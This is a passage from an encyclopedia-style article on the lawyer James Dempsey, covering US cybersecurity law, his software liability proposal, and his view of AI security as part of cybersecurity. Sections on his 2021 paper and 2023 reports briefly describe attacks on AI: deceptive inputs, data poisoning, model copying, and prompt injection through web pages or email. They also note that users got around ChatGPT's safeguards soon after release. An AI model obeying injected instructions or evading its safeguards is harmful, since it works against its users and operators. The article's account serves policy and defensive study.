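# Jim Dempsey on software liability, AI security and cyber law

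## James Dempsey and the US cybersecurity law he writes about

James X. Dempsey is an American lawyer who teaches cybersecurity law at the University of California, Berkeley, and advises a Stanford program on technology and security policy. Cybersecurity law covers who must protect computer systems and data from attack, and who pays when the protection fails. Dempsey has written about most of this field, but two arguments stand out in his work since 2021. He argues that companies that develop and sell software and online services should be legally liable for security flaws they could have avoided. He also argues that attacks on artificial intelligence systems are a cybersecurity problem and that existing cybersecurity law and practice should cover them.

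### Career

Dempsey worked on civil liberties before he turned to cybersecurity law. After attending Yale and Harvard Law School and starting his career at a Washington law firm, he was assistant counsel to the House Judiciary Committee from 1985 to 1995. According to an older biography from the Federalist Society, his work there included FBI oversight and electronic surveillance law. From 1997 to 2014 he held several leadership posts at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit that works on privacy and internet policy. In 2012 President Obama appointed him to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that oversees counterterrorism programs. He served there part-time until January 2017 while also directing the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology, a post he held until May 2021.

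For most of those years he focused on what the government may do to citizens, and later he focused more on what companies owe their customers. He has taught cybersecurity law since 2015, as Bracy notes in *A chat with Jim Dempsey about 'Cybersecurity Law Fundamentals'*, and in 2021 he moved to Stanford to work with Andrew Grotto, the director of the program he joined. Their project, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *James X. Dempsey Joins the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, was about "reasonableness" in regulation and in tort law, the branch of law under which an injured party sues for compensation. The question of how much precaution is reasonable underlies nearly everything he has since written about software.

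Dempsey holds at least two posts in 2026, as senior policy adviser to the Stanford program and lecturer at Berkeley's law school. CISAC's *James X. Dempsey*, his biography from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, lists no other current posts, and Sherman, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) introduced him the same way in a January podcast. In 2025 he was also managing director of the Cybersecurity Law Center at the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, and a part-time judge on the Data Protection Review Court in the Justice Department, according to IAPP's *Jim Dempsey*. It is unclear whether he still holds either of those posts.

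### The textbook

Dempsey published the first edition of his textbook in 2021. He wrote the 630-page second edition, *Cybersecurity Law Fundamentals* (Dempsey and Carlin, 2024), with John Carlin, a partner at the law firm Paul Weiss and a former Justice Department official. They wrote it for readers who need an overview, especially a company's general counsel, its chief lawyer. In the CISAC interview *Understanding the Evolving Terrain of Cybersecurity Law*, Dempsey explained that the book follows a general counsel through an attack. The lawyer's first instinct is that the company is a crime victim, so the opening chapters cover criminal law. Then the company has to notify its customers and perhaps its investors, class actions arrive, and regulators open investigations. If a foreign state was behind the attack, the lawyer also needs national security law, and the book closes with the president's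 powers over foreign trade and investment.

Dempsey revised every chapter for the second edition, and its treatment of lawsuits over stolen data shows why. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court seemed to bar people from suing for damages in federal court over a mere risk of future harm. Many victims of data theft can show only such a risk because they can't point to any resulting fraud. Lower courts have continued to allow their suits, and the book sets out eight theories those courts have used.

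Little about the book's treatment of AI is public. The publisher's list of topics includes liability for insecure products and software but not AI, and Dempsey did not bring AI up in the CISAC interview, where he stressed operational technology, the devices that control industrial processes. He has dealt with AI in separate papers and articles. One of these, *Stitching Together the Cybersecurity Patchwork Quilt* (2024), examines a Commerce Department proposal to require US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that trained a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. Dempsey relayed doubts from other lawyers, who said that an existing privacy statute forbids many of the same companies to disclose who their customers are without a court order or similar process, and that advanced foreign attackers may be impossible to identify anyway.

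### A patchwork of rules

Dempsey calls the law in his textbook a "crazy quilt" because lawmakers and courts have assembled it from doctrines made for other purposes. The broadest piece is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which is more than a century old and forbids unfair or deceptive trade practices. Since a 2002 case against the drug company Eli Lilly, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has treated the failure to protect personal data as one such practice. It has brought dozens of cases, and nearly all ended in settlements.

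Dempsey described how broadly the commission now interprets those two adjectives in *Jim Dempsey and John Carlin on U.S. Cybersecurity Law and Policy* (2024), a podcast with Stephanie Pell of Lawfare, an online publication on national security law. Global Tel*Link, a company that runs phone and payment services for prisons, had left data unencrypted on a cloud server, and thieves took records on more than half a million people. The FTC objected to the poor security, the late notice of the breach, public statements that played it down, and later bids in which the company told prison authorities that it had never suffered an attack. All 50 states already require companies to notify people whose data they have lost, but Dempsey thought it remarkable that the FTC had now interpreted Section 5 as a national notice requirement.

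Rules of this kind protect personal information, and many take effect only after a loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 rule also applies only after an incident. It requires a publicly traded company to disclose a cyber incident within four days of judging it important to investors. Dempsey expected the rule to have "probably zero impact" on security practices.

Until 2021 the federal government mostly left the security of critical infrastructure to its owners. That May, a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, hit the Colonial Pipeline company. It cut the flow of fuel to the East Coast for days and caused lines at gas stations. The Transportation Security Administration responded with binding directives for pipelines, then for railroads and aviation. In 2024 the Coast Guard took similar steps for ports. About 80 percent of the ship-to-shore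 cranes at US ports come from China and can be controlled remotely by design, so the Coast Guard ordered their owners and operators to manage the risk. It also proposed broader rules for ports and vessels, which would require each facility to have a security plan approved by the Coast Guard.

Elsewhere the effort failed, and drinking water is Dempsey's most frequent example. Federal law requires states to survey the operations and technology of their water systems. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told the states in a memo that this included the computerized controls that now run valves and filters. State attorneys general and the water industry sued, arguing among other things that the agency could not impose such a duty by memo. A federal appeals court blocked the memo, and the EPA withdrew it. Hackers working for Iran, China and Russia have all broken into American water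 systems, but as of Dempsey's September 2024 article, the White House could only write to governors asking them to have default passwords changed.

Dempsey would fix this with a few words of legislation. When Congress defined a "reliability standard" for the electricity grid, it included the phrase "including cybersecurity protection", which is now the legal basis for a full set of mandatory security standards for the grid. Dempsey drafted three ways to write cybersecurity into the law on water systems. The first would let the EPA issue a national cybersecurity regulation, perhaps only for systems that serve more than 3,300 people. The second would let a state keep its enforcement role only if it adopted adequate standards of its own, and the third would write the EPA's blocked interpretation into the statute. Explicit wording matters more since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper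 Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

Clear authority may not be enough to produce a rule, though. In April 2024 Dempsey predicted a rule within months for hospitals that take Medicare and Medicaid payments. He thought the government would be on "very solid footing", since a hospital could decline the money if it disliked the conditions. But in July 2025, in *The Cybersecurity Patchwork Quilt Remains Incomplete*, he reported that the plan "went nowhere". Similarly, after Chinese hackers penetrated deep into American phone networks, the Biden administration did not propose a response until its last days, and the incoming chair of the Federal Communications Commission immediately rejected it.

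Lawfare's *The Military's Operational Technology Cyber Vulnerabilities* presents a 2025 study by Dempsey and Grotto of how far military bases in the United States depend on vulnerable control systems, both on the bases and in the civilian infrastructure that serves them.

### Why software makers rarely pay

Nearly all of these duties fall on the breached organization. Carlin said in the April 2024 podcast that most of the regulation under discussion was government action against victims. The company that wrote the flawed software usually owes the victim nothing, mainly because of its contracts.

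In an earlier conversation with Pell, *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability* (2024), Dempsey explained how software makers avoid liability. Anyone who sells goods in the United States makes an implied promise that there is nothing significantly wrong with them. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted, contains this promise but lets the seller cancel it with phrases such as "as is". Software makers do cancel it, and they also disclaim liability for any losses their products cause. Massachusetts forbids such disclaimers for consumer products, and a federal act of 1975 restricts them in some consumer transactions. Neither law helps much, because the code's promise applies to the sale of goods, whereas software makers mostly license their programs, and courts have never settled whether software is a good or a service. Businesses also bear most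 of the losses, and consumer law does little for them.

A customer could try to get around the contract by suing in tort, for negligence or for a defective product, but the economic loss rule is an obstacle. If a product has injured nobody and damaged no other property, courts generally limit the buyer to the remedies in the contract. For example, a retailer that lost a week's revenue because an attacker exploited its payment software would have a purely financial loss, so a court would generally limit it to the remedies in its contract, which contains the disclaimer. FindLaw's *Avoiding Tort Claims for Defective Hardware & Software*, a guide for lawyers who defend computer companies, describes several cases that depended on whether the loss was "economic" in this sense.

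A plaintiff who got past both barriers would still have to show that the software maker fell below the standard of care, the level of precaution the law requires, and nobody has defined that standard for software. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* describes this gap and tort law's focus on physical harm as part of a "liability wall" around the industry.

Dempsey doubts that large customers can bargain for better terms. He cites a 2025 open letter by Patrick Opet, chief information security officer of JPMorgan Chase. Opet complained that software makers put new features ahead of security, and appealed to other businesses to join in demanding better. Dempsey took the appeal as an implicit admission that even a bank of that size could not solve the problem alone. One letter is weak evidence about a whole market, but few customers have more leverage than JPMorgan.

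### The 2023 strategy and the "third rail"

In March 2023 the Biden administration published a National Cybersecurity Strategy that proposed to change this. Dempsey estimated that about 80 percent of it continued policies from the Obama and Trump years. It was the first White House strategy to call for software liability, which the security expert Bruce Schneier had urged since at least 2003, as he recalled in *New National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023). CRN's *5 Things To Know On The White House’s National Cybersecurity Strategy* quotes the administration's view that markets often reward companies for introducing vulnerable products, and that software makers use their market position to escape liability by contract.

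The remedy was to be an act of Congress. *Cybersecurity's Third Rail* (2023), which Dempsey published the day the strategy appeared, sets out the law's three elements. The law would stop software makers from disclaiming liability by contract, establish a standard of care, and create a safe harbor, which protects a company from liability if it can show that it followed specified practices. The administration's own wording, which Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers* reproduces, was more cautious. A law that followed it would have prevented only companies "with market power" from "fully" disclaiming liability, and would have set higher standards of care only for "specific high-risk scenarios". Many disclaimers could have remained in force.

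Dempsey gave three reasons why software liability had been a "third rail" in American politics, a subject too dangerous to touch: manufacturers objected, policymakers feared for innovation, and the legal questions were hard. He nonetheless presented the proposal as an old principle applied to a newer industry. Early car makers also denied liability, arguing that they had no contract with drivers because they sold to dealers, and that other firms had made the parts. In 1916 Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, rejected both arguments in a case about a faulty wheel and held Buick responsible for the finished car. Dempsey concludes that responsibility belongs with the company best placed to know the product and control how it is made.

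The comparison is persuasive as an argument about who can best prevent harm, but it carries less weight as a legal precedent. Buick's defense was that it had no contract with the driver, while a software maker relies on a contract that the user has accepted. The Buick case also concerned a bodily injury, so the economic loss rule did not bar the claim. Cardozo could change the law through a court ruling, but Dempsey accepts that overcoming the disclaimers in software contracts would probably take legislation.

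Techdirt, a technology policy site, opposed software liability altogether. Its article argued that code is expression, so a legal duty to write it in a certain way would violate the First Amendment. Dempsey did not address that point in his article. Techdirt also warned that liability would drive volunteers away from open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change. The administration had partly addressed this concern. In a passage that Pillsbury's *Biden Administration Proposes Cyber Strategy Shift* quotes, it said responsibility should not fall on the open-source developer of a component in a commercial product. Techdirt's practical objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that many courts would each decide what secure software means, at great expense, and that a safe harbor is worth little to a company that must go to trial to prove it qualifies. Dempsey shares much of this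 worry. He told Pell that leaving the question to judges and juries would mean "chaos for decades", and his 2024 proposal starts from the need for a standard of care that courts can measure objectively.

The Biden administration never proposed a bill. Dempsey returned to the subject in February 2025, a month into President Trump's second term, with *The MAGA Case for Software Liability*. He opened by conceding that one would normally assume Biden's call was dead.

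## Attacks on AI systems as a cybersecurity problem: the 2021 paper and the 2023 report

Dempsey began working on AI security before the White House took up software liability. In November 2021, he and Grotto proposed in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* that companies and government agencies handle flaws in AI systems through the procedures they already use for other software. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, funded the research.

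The paper is mostly about machine learning, in which a program learns its behavior from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It draws on adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on AI models and defenses against them. By one count, researchers published more than 1,900 academic articles in this field between 2014 and 2019.

Some attackers give a trained model deceptive inputs. In one experiment, researchers changed one pixel in each image and fooled three image-recognition networks on 64 to 72 percent of the images they tested. Other attackers corrupt the data a model learns from. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, began sending racist tweets within hours of its launch because users had fed it abusive material. An attacker can also copy a model by sending it many queries and studying the answers, then use the copy to prepare attacks on the original.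 Similar methods can reveal private information in the training data. Because AI systems are software, they also have ordinary software flaws.

Microsoft had surveyed 28 companies, non-profits and government bodies and found that 25 lacked the tools to protect their machine learning systems. Dempsey and Grotto saw this as a lack of awareness, which they considered the first problem to solve.

### The dilemma and the proposed solution

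A vulnerability is a particular flaw in a particular product that an attacker can exploit. Outside researchers find many of them, and vulnerability disclosure is the set of rules and channels for reporting them. A company typically publishes a policy that lists the systems outsiders may probe, the methods they may not use, and how long they must wait before going public. In return, it promises not to hold them legally liable. In vulnerability management, the company then checks the flaw, ranks it against others, and fixes it or limits its effects. In September 2020, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, ordered federal agencies to adopt disclosure policies.

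Dempsey and Grotto argued that these practices already cover AI. Security specialists try to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information systems, and attacks on AI threaten all three. Extracting training data breaches confidentiality. Deceiving a model or corrupting its data undermines its integrity, and the model becomes unavailable if its operator stops trusting it and takes it offline.

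But hardly anyone applied the practices to AI. Dempsey (2021) called this a dilemma in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*. Separate rules for AI would cut it off from the existing body of security law and experience, but if a general policy never mentioned AI, many of the people applying it would not realize that it covered AI.

Dempsey and Grotto proposed assuming that existing policies cover AI and, at least for a while, also saying so in the text. They expected the extra wording to become unnecessary once people thought of AI models as another type of software. They also recognized that a lawyer might take a mention of AI in one policy to mean that policies without such a mention exclude it, and they asked readers not to draw that conclusion.

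Most of their specific requests were therefore for small additions to documents that agencies had already issued or were drafting:

- **CISA** should state that its order on disclosure policies covers AI systems, and should begin to identify what is different about reporting flaws in them.
- **NIST** should name AI in its guidance on the security of software that the government buys, and in its guidelines on vulnerability disclosure. It should also design its planned framework for AI risk as an extension of its work on other digital risks.
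- **The Office of Management and Budget (OMB)**, which oversees federal agencies for the White House, should carry out an order that President Trump had signed in December 2020. Agencies were to review the AI they used and fix or retire anything that did not meet the order's principles, one of which was security. OMB had missed a June 2021 deadline to publish its plans for guidance.

They also wanted the "software bill of materials", a list of a program's components, to name any ready-made models a product contains, because a flaw in such a model can carry over into the product.

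The request to OMB would probably have had the most effect, because agencies would have had to inspect systems already in use. The other requests would have led to statements that a rule applied to AI.

### The workshop and its recommendations

In July 2022 Dempsey's Stanford program and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought together specialists from industry, government, universities and law. The resulting report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring et al., 2023), appeared the following April. Dempsey was one of its 17 authors, and CSET lists others from Microsoft, NVIDIA, DeepMind and CISA. The report presents its recommendations as the view of most participants, though individual authors did not necessarily endorse every one.

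Most earlier work had relied on academic experiments, so Dempsey asked the workshop whether the danger to AI in real use was only theoretical. In *Addressing the Security Risks of AI*, Dempsey (2023) recalled that the participants from industry and government all said it was real. Some added that digital systems had so many other vulnerabilities that attackers did not yet need to attack the AI. Everyone expected attacks on AI to become more frequent.

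The public record at the time gave this only limited support. By September 2022 the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the government, had collected 15 case studies of attacks on AI. Only one, the Tay case, resembled a real-world attack of a type that academics study. The national database of vulnerabilities had one entry about a flaw in a machine learning model, a spam filter. Musser and colleagues thought MITRE's list was probably a severe undercount, since companies have reasons not to publicize such incidents. Their call for early action therefore depended heavily on the judgment of people who ran these systems. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and users soon began sharing prompts that made it ignore its safety rules.

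Two of the report's 11 recommendations concern the law. Among the other nine, the first group applies the 2021 paper's idea. Organizations should manage security risks throughout an AI system's life, and researchers and companies should experiment with extending existing security processes to AI. Specialists in attacks on AI should also consult people who study bias and reliability, who have long examined how poor data and design choices cause harm.

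The next group is about how organizations behave. Companies that use AI should share information about attacks. They had no trusted forum for doing so and rarely told even their peers or customers. They should build security in from the start, since some flaws are hard or impossible to remove after training. They should also be open about AI that influences decisions on matters such as jobs, credit or health care. At a minimum, people should generally know when such a system is being used to assess them. Many participants also wanted companies to disclose major trade-offs, such as between security and accuracy, but not every vulnerability. Dempsey and Grotto had pointed out in 2021 that naming the dataset behind a model helps outsiders judge the model but also shows attackers which data to corrupt.

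The last group of recommendations is about research. Musser and colleagues asked for closer cooperation between academics and security practitioners, because many academic studies assumed unrealistic attackers who could alter individual pixels. They wanted public research money to support AI security, including free tools for engineers. One participant said that adding a model to a product takes two lines of code, while adding defenses can take hundreds. Musser and colleagues also asked the government to go beyond writing standards and provide test facilities or audits, as it already did for face recognition.

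### Why the authors did not propose an AI security law

Dempsey and his co-authors thought that existing law already covered AI security to some degree. Contract law, negligence, product liability, consumer protection, privacy law and government purchasing rules can all apply when someone attacks an AI system, but courts and regulators had not worked out how. General cybersecurity law offered little guidance, because disclaimers, the economic loss rule and limits on who may sue had kept nearly all cases from reaching a ruling on whether a company's security was good enough. If Congress had written a standard of care for AI, it would have done so before anyone had settled one for ordinary software.

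The participants concluded that they did not understand the law well enough to know whether it needed major changes. Dempsey wrote that it was unclear what an AI security law would contain or how it would differ from the growing body of cybersecurity law.

Instead, they asked each existing regulator with authority over cybersecurity to explain how flaws in AI fit within that authority and to issue concrete guidance on minimum security standards. Their model was earlier work on discrimination, in which several federal agencies and New York's financial regulator had explained how older laws apply to biased algorithms. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, might treat it as unfair to release a model with flaws the company could reasonably anticipate, or as deceptive to exaggerate a model's robustness, although no case had yet gone that far.

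This approach depends on agencies being willing to act, and the report contains evidence that many were not. A 2019 executive order directed agencies to document any authority they might have to regulate AI, but many declined to respond or gave very superficial answers.

The other legal recommendation was to leave the anti-hacking laws alone. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, largely punishes people who enter a computer without authorization, and many attacks on AI require no entry. For example, researchers had shown that a few pieces of tape could make a car's vision system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. If someone did this on a real road and hurt people, prosecutors might struggle to use the hacking law but could probably charge the attacker with endangerment. If the harm was financial, they could often use the wire fraud law. The authors saw little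 need for a new crime of "AI hacking", and they feared that a loosely worded one would repeat the problems of the existing act, which critics had long called too broad.

Researchers who test AI systems in good faith also face this uncertainty. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) described the act's application to their work as "complex and confusing". The act prohibits damaging a computer without authorization and defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system, which could include some experiments on models.

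Musser and colleagues pointed to developments that had reduced the legal risk to researchers. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that people do not commit unauthorized access merely by using information they are allowed to see in a way that the terms of service forbid. In May 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, however, so researchers are better protected by a disclosure policy in which the company permits testing. This is a practical reason for such policies to mention AI, because researchers who cannot tell whether a policy covers a model do not know whether they may test it.

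### Language models and the proposed pause

Dempsey was much harsher in *Generative AI* (2023), a paper on language models that the trade group NetChoice commissioned and published the same month. He accused OpenAI and Microsoft of rushing ChatGPT and GPT-4 into other products despite risks that OpenAI itself had acknowledged. He proposed five criteria for judging such models: secure design, careful deployment, transparency, confidentiality of users' data, and vulnerability management. In his view, the two companies had failed on all five.

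His main example was prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that a language model treats as an instruction, overriding the instructions of the company that built it. The attacker can place the text in a web page or email that the model will read later. This is most dangerous when the model can act for its user, for instance by sending email. Researchers at the company Preamble reported the problem to OpenAI in May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI later hired outside experts to examine the cybersecurity risks of GPT-4, but according to Dempsey, its technical paper covered only whether the model could help attackers, not whether it could withstand an attack.

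The paper presents good evidence that these products were insecure, since users got around the safeguards of both ChatGPT and GPT-4 within hours of release. Its comparison between companies is weaker. Dempsey wrote that many technology companies were working on AI with more care than OpenAI, but he did not assess any of their models against his criteria, and he described prompt injection as a problem of language models in general. The lack of such an assessment matters more because a trade group paid for the work.

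Also in April 2023, Dempsey's article on the Stanford and Georgetown report discussed an open letter in which Elon Musk and thousands of others called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. He called such a pause "highly improbable", and none followed. He thought that China was unlikely to join and that the leading American developers were too captivated by the benefits of AI to slow down, even though they admitted the risks. He did not say whether a pause would be desirable. He presented the gradual but urgent inclusion of AI in cybersecurity governance as achievable.

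### Is AI security really a subset of cybersecurity?

Prompt injection is a good test of Dempsey's claim. OpenAI's documentation compared it to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for data. The resemblance supports Dempsey. However, programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate, while Musser and colleagues noted that the remedies for this class of flaws do not generally seem to work for AI.

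Many other AI flaws are also hard to fix. A company may have to retrain the model, which can be expensive, make it worse at its normal work and introduce new flaws. Dempsey and Grotto described defensive distillation, which one team had proposed to make neural networks more robust. Another team soon developed three attacks that defeated it every time. If a company constantly updates its model, or adapts it separately for many devices, a fix for one version may not work on another. It can also be unclear what counts as an attack, since someone who is just wearing sunglasses may confuse a face recognition system.

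Security teams track vulnerabilities by number, and each number normally refers to a flaw in an identifiable product. Many AI flaws are closer to weaknesses, which are general types of flaw that come with a widely used method and belong to nobody in particular. Dempsey and Grotto were unsure whether the numbering system could be adapted to cover these. This matters because when a contract requires a supplier to patch all known vulnerabilities, people often take that to mean the numbered ones.

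These differences affect disclosure most of all. Researchers normally keep a flaw secret for a while so that the software maker can fix it, but that reason for secrecy disappears if no fix is possible. Workshop participants could not agree on what should happen then. One wanted more secrecy, because publishing a flaw that nobody can fix helps attackers, while another wanted less so that users could protect themselves. Georgetown researchers made the related argument in *Securing AI* that since AI flaws often cannot be patched cleanly, the burden of dealing with them moves to users.

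Dempsey accepts most of these facts but not the conclusion that AI needs its own system. Vulnerability management has always included limiting damage as well as repairing flaws, and he and Grotto wrote that for AI the best choice may more often be not to use a vulnerable model. The workshop participants likewise found the differences too small to justify separate processes. Musser and colleagues added that managers of ordinary computer systems already leave known vulnerabilities in place when a patch would take too much time or trouble.

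His answer is convincing on who should be in charge. A company needs someone to receive reports, rank risks and decide whether to switch a system off, and it would gain little from a second office that did this for AI. But his answer does not solve the problem of repair, and a report about an AI model may lead only to a warning. Managers may also wrongly take the word "subset" to mean that their current security staff can simply take on AI. Musser and colleagues warned against this unless the staff get more training and resources.

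### How far practice has followed

A study of 264 companies that sell AI products found that 36 percent had no disclosure policy and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks in theirs. Almost half therefore had a policy that did not mention AI risks, the omission Dempsey and Grotto warned about in 2021. Some of these companies may still accept reports about their models, but a researcher could not tell from the policy. The federal government addressed the subject in AI clauses of its 2025 executive orders.

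The legal basis for information sharing is less certain than it was when the workshop met. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. If attacks on AI are cyber threats, as Dempsey maintains, the law should also protect companies that report those attacks. But Congress has let the law lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). A short-term funding bill postponed its next expiration from September 30, 2026, to December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

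Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). They hope to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. However, Starks (2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*) described a standoff that had already lasted more than a year. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). In late November the law was still due to expire on December 11.

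## The 2024 proposal to make software makers liable

In its 2023 strategy, the White House called for software liability without saying how secure a program would have to be. Dempsey proposed an answer in January 2024 in *Standards for Software Liability*, the first of a series of papers for Lawfare. He assumed that software makers should be liable only when a product is unreasonably insecure, not for every flaw, because perfectly secure software would be far too expensive and may be impossible to write. A software maker therefore has to be able to tell before release whether its product is secure enough, and a court has to be able to check afterward.

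### Four legal theories

Dempsey looked for a starting point in four areas of law and found that they all left open the question "How buggy is too buggy?"

Warranty law implies a promise that goods are "merchantable", or fit to be sold. Congress could extend that promise to licensed programs and online services and forbid software makers to cancel it. Courts would then have to decide whether a given program was merchantable, and Dempsey told Pell that no one really knows what that means for software.

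Under negligence law, a customer would have to show that the software maker had taken too little care. Trey Herr and colleagues at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, favored this approach but acknowledged that someone would still have to define the standard of care.

Products liability concerns the product itself, so it does not matter who made a design decision or what the engineers wrote to each other about it. In 2023, Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky of Fordham Law School proposed applying design defect, a branch of products liability, to software. A design is defective if the maker rejected a reasonable alternative that would have cost little more, and the product was unreasonably dangerous as a result. Dempsey credits Sharma and Zipursky with the idea of judging the product. But their test depends on the word "reasonable", and juries do not explain how they interpret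 it. They typically answer yes or no on a form and fill in a sum of money, so other software makers learn little from the verdict.

The fourth possibility is certification, in which a company or an outside examiner vouches for the software. Dempsey thought the European Union's voluntary system was too complicated for the United States. The federal government had begun to require attestations from its own suppliers, and a false one can lead to penalties under the False Claims Act, but private customers cannot use that law. Companies would still need a standard to attest to.

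Courts could develop a standard one case at a time, as they did for cars before there were federal safety rules. That took decades, and Dempsey thinks the security problem is too urgent to wait. He would also rather companies spend money on engineers than on lawyers.

### Process standards and product standards

Dempsey considers NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, published in February 2022, too indefinite to serve as the standard for liability. It is mostly a process standard, which covers how a company develops software and sets few requirements for how secure the result must be. A software maker identifies its own risks, sets its own security requirements and documents how it meets them. It should follow secure coding practices "appropriate to the development languages and environment", but it decides which ones are appropriate. A company that underestimates its risks can therefore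 follow every step and still release an insecure product. Dempsey finds the same vagueness in an international framework for aircraft software and in CISA's 2023 guidance, which recommends regular meetings with company executives. He acknowledges that NIST never meant its framework to be a legal standard.

Other industries have product standards. A lawnmower must have a control that stops the blade within three seconds. Brake fluid must not boil below a certain temperature, and electrical codes specify the grade of copper wire for a given load. An inspector can check these things without knowing how the company works. Private associations draft most building codes, and cities and counties then turn them into law, which offers one way to write such rules. Dempsey draws on the computer scientist Carl Landwehr, who had proposed "building codes for building code" and had worked on guides for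 medical devices and power systems.

The comparison is limited because an inspector can check the boiling point of brake fluid with a single measurement, while a large program may contain the same coding mistake in any of thousands of places. Finding a flaw by testing is much easier than showing that none remains.

### The floor, the defect test and the safe harbor

The floor is a list of known flaws that software must not contain. Dempsey's examples include default passwords and two common coding errors. In path traversal, an attacker manipulates a file name to reach parts of a system that should be closed to outsiders. In a buffer overflow, a program accepts more data than it has room for, which can let an attacker insert malicious code.

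Dempsey bases the floor on records of real attacks. CISA publishes an annual list of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit most often, and in 2023 it also identified the weakness behind each one. There are hundreds of thousands of known vulnerabilities, but MITRE's list of weaknesses had only 934 entries at the start of 2024. MITRE also publishes an annual list of the worst weaknesses. Dempsey estimated that close to half of them had appeared on it every year since 2019, so a floor would not go out of date quickly.

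CISA would select the weaknesses that are concrete enough to serve as legal rules, perhaps a few dozen or a hundred, and would consult the public before adopting them. Dempsey expected the industry to push for a weaker list. If an attacker exploited a flaw on the list, the software maker would be liable almost automatically. Dempsey called this "a zone of automatic liability", as quoted in Resilient Cyber's *Software*, a newsletter article that summarizes the paper.

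Dempsey would apply the design-defect test from products liability to all other flaws. Programmers in an informal working group he helped coordinate had told him repeatedly that software is too complex and changes too fast for any list to cover everything. Courts would apply the test case by case, the kind of litigation he had hoped to avoid, but he told Pell he saw "no way around that".

The safe harbor limits this second kind of liability. A software maker that had followed a set of robust development practices would not be liable for hard-to-detect flaws above the floor. Dempsey returns to process standards for this purpose because good practices make secure software more likely, though they cannot guarantee it. His examples are fuzz testing (feeding random input to a program to see whether it breaks), static analysis (using a tool to search the code for mistakes), and records of where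 each component came from. He thought NIST's framework would need sharper wording first. CISA could do this, or the software profession could draft the practices and a government agency approve them, as already happens with security standards for the electricity grid. Dempsey also favored the safe harbor because he expected the industry's lobbyists to "crush" any bill that allowed unlimited liability.

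Congress would have to pass a law to put the proposal into effect, since software makers could otherwise keep relying on their disclaimers and the economic loss rule. Dempsey was thinking mainly of lawsuits by business customers. A regulator such as the FTC could enforce the rules instead, but he was not sure any agency had enough expertise and resources. CISA would write the floor but not enforce it, because it is not a regulator and does not want to become one.

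Customers could sue only if an attacker had exploited the flaw and caused them actual damage. Some members of the working group wanted liability for any flaw at all. Dempsey feared that this would attract people who search for flaws just to sue over them. He called the restriction "sort of a big give to industry".

Dempsey expects software makers and users to share responsibility but gives no formula for dividing it. *Software Security Liability Regimes* (Bradbury, 2024) quotes his call for a "fact-finding process that allocates responsibility between them", with users' duties coming from negligence law and the rules of each industry. Bruce Schneier, who supports the proposal, pointed out in *On Software Liabilities* (2024) that courts already divide blame for car accidents among drivers, manufacturers and road designers. Software raises some harder questions. Sandy Carielli, an analyst at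 the research company Forrester, asked Bradbury how long a business may take to install an update before a breach becomes its own fault. In critical infrastructure, checking that an update is safe can take months.

### An illustration with two flaws

As an illustration, take the retailer from the earlier example, which lost a week's revenue after an attacker exploited its payment software.

Suppose the flaw was SQL injection. The software has a search box for order numbers, and it builds a database command that includes whatever the user types there. The attacker types an order number followed by text that the database treats as part of the command, and the database returns every customer's records. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately. SQL injection is on MITRE's list, and CISA would very likely include it in the floor. The retailer would have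 to prove that the product contained the flaw and that the attack through it caused the loss. The software maker could not defend itself with records of careful testing, because the safe harbor does not cover flaws on the floor. It could still argue that the retailer shared the blame, for instance by ignoring an update for six months.

Now suppose the software gave a cashier a manager's powers whenever a refund and a password reset arrived in the same thousandth of a second. MITRE lists timing errors as a general type, but they vary so much that CISA might well leave them off the floor. The retailer would then need expert witnesses to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the flaw at little extra cost. Even if they convinced the court, the software maker could avoid paying by proving that it had followed the approved practices and that its tests had missed the flaw.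 In that case, the retailer would bear the whole loss, as it generally does today. If the software maker had skipped those tests, it would have to pay.

Dempsey's wording leaves some doubt about flaws between these extremes. If the safe harbor protects software makers only from liability for "hard-to-detect" flaws, a court must decide how hard a flaw was to detect, which is another question about what is reasonable. Musser (2025) reports in *Software Torts and Software Contracts* that scholars disagree on whether a company should prove in court that it qualifies for a safe harbor or obtain a certificate in advance. Without a certificate, Techdirt's complaint about having to go to trial still applies.

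### Can anyone write the standards?

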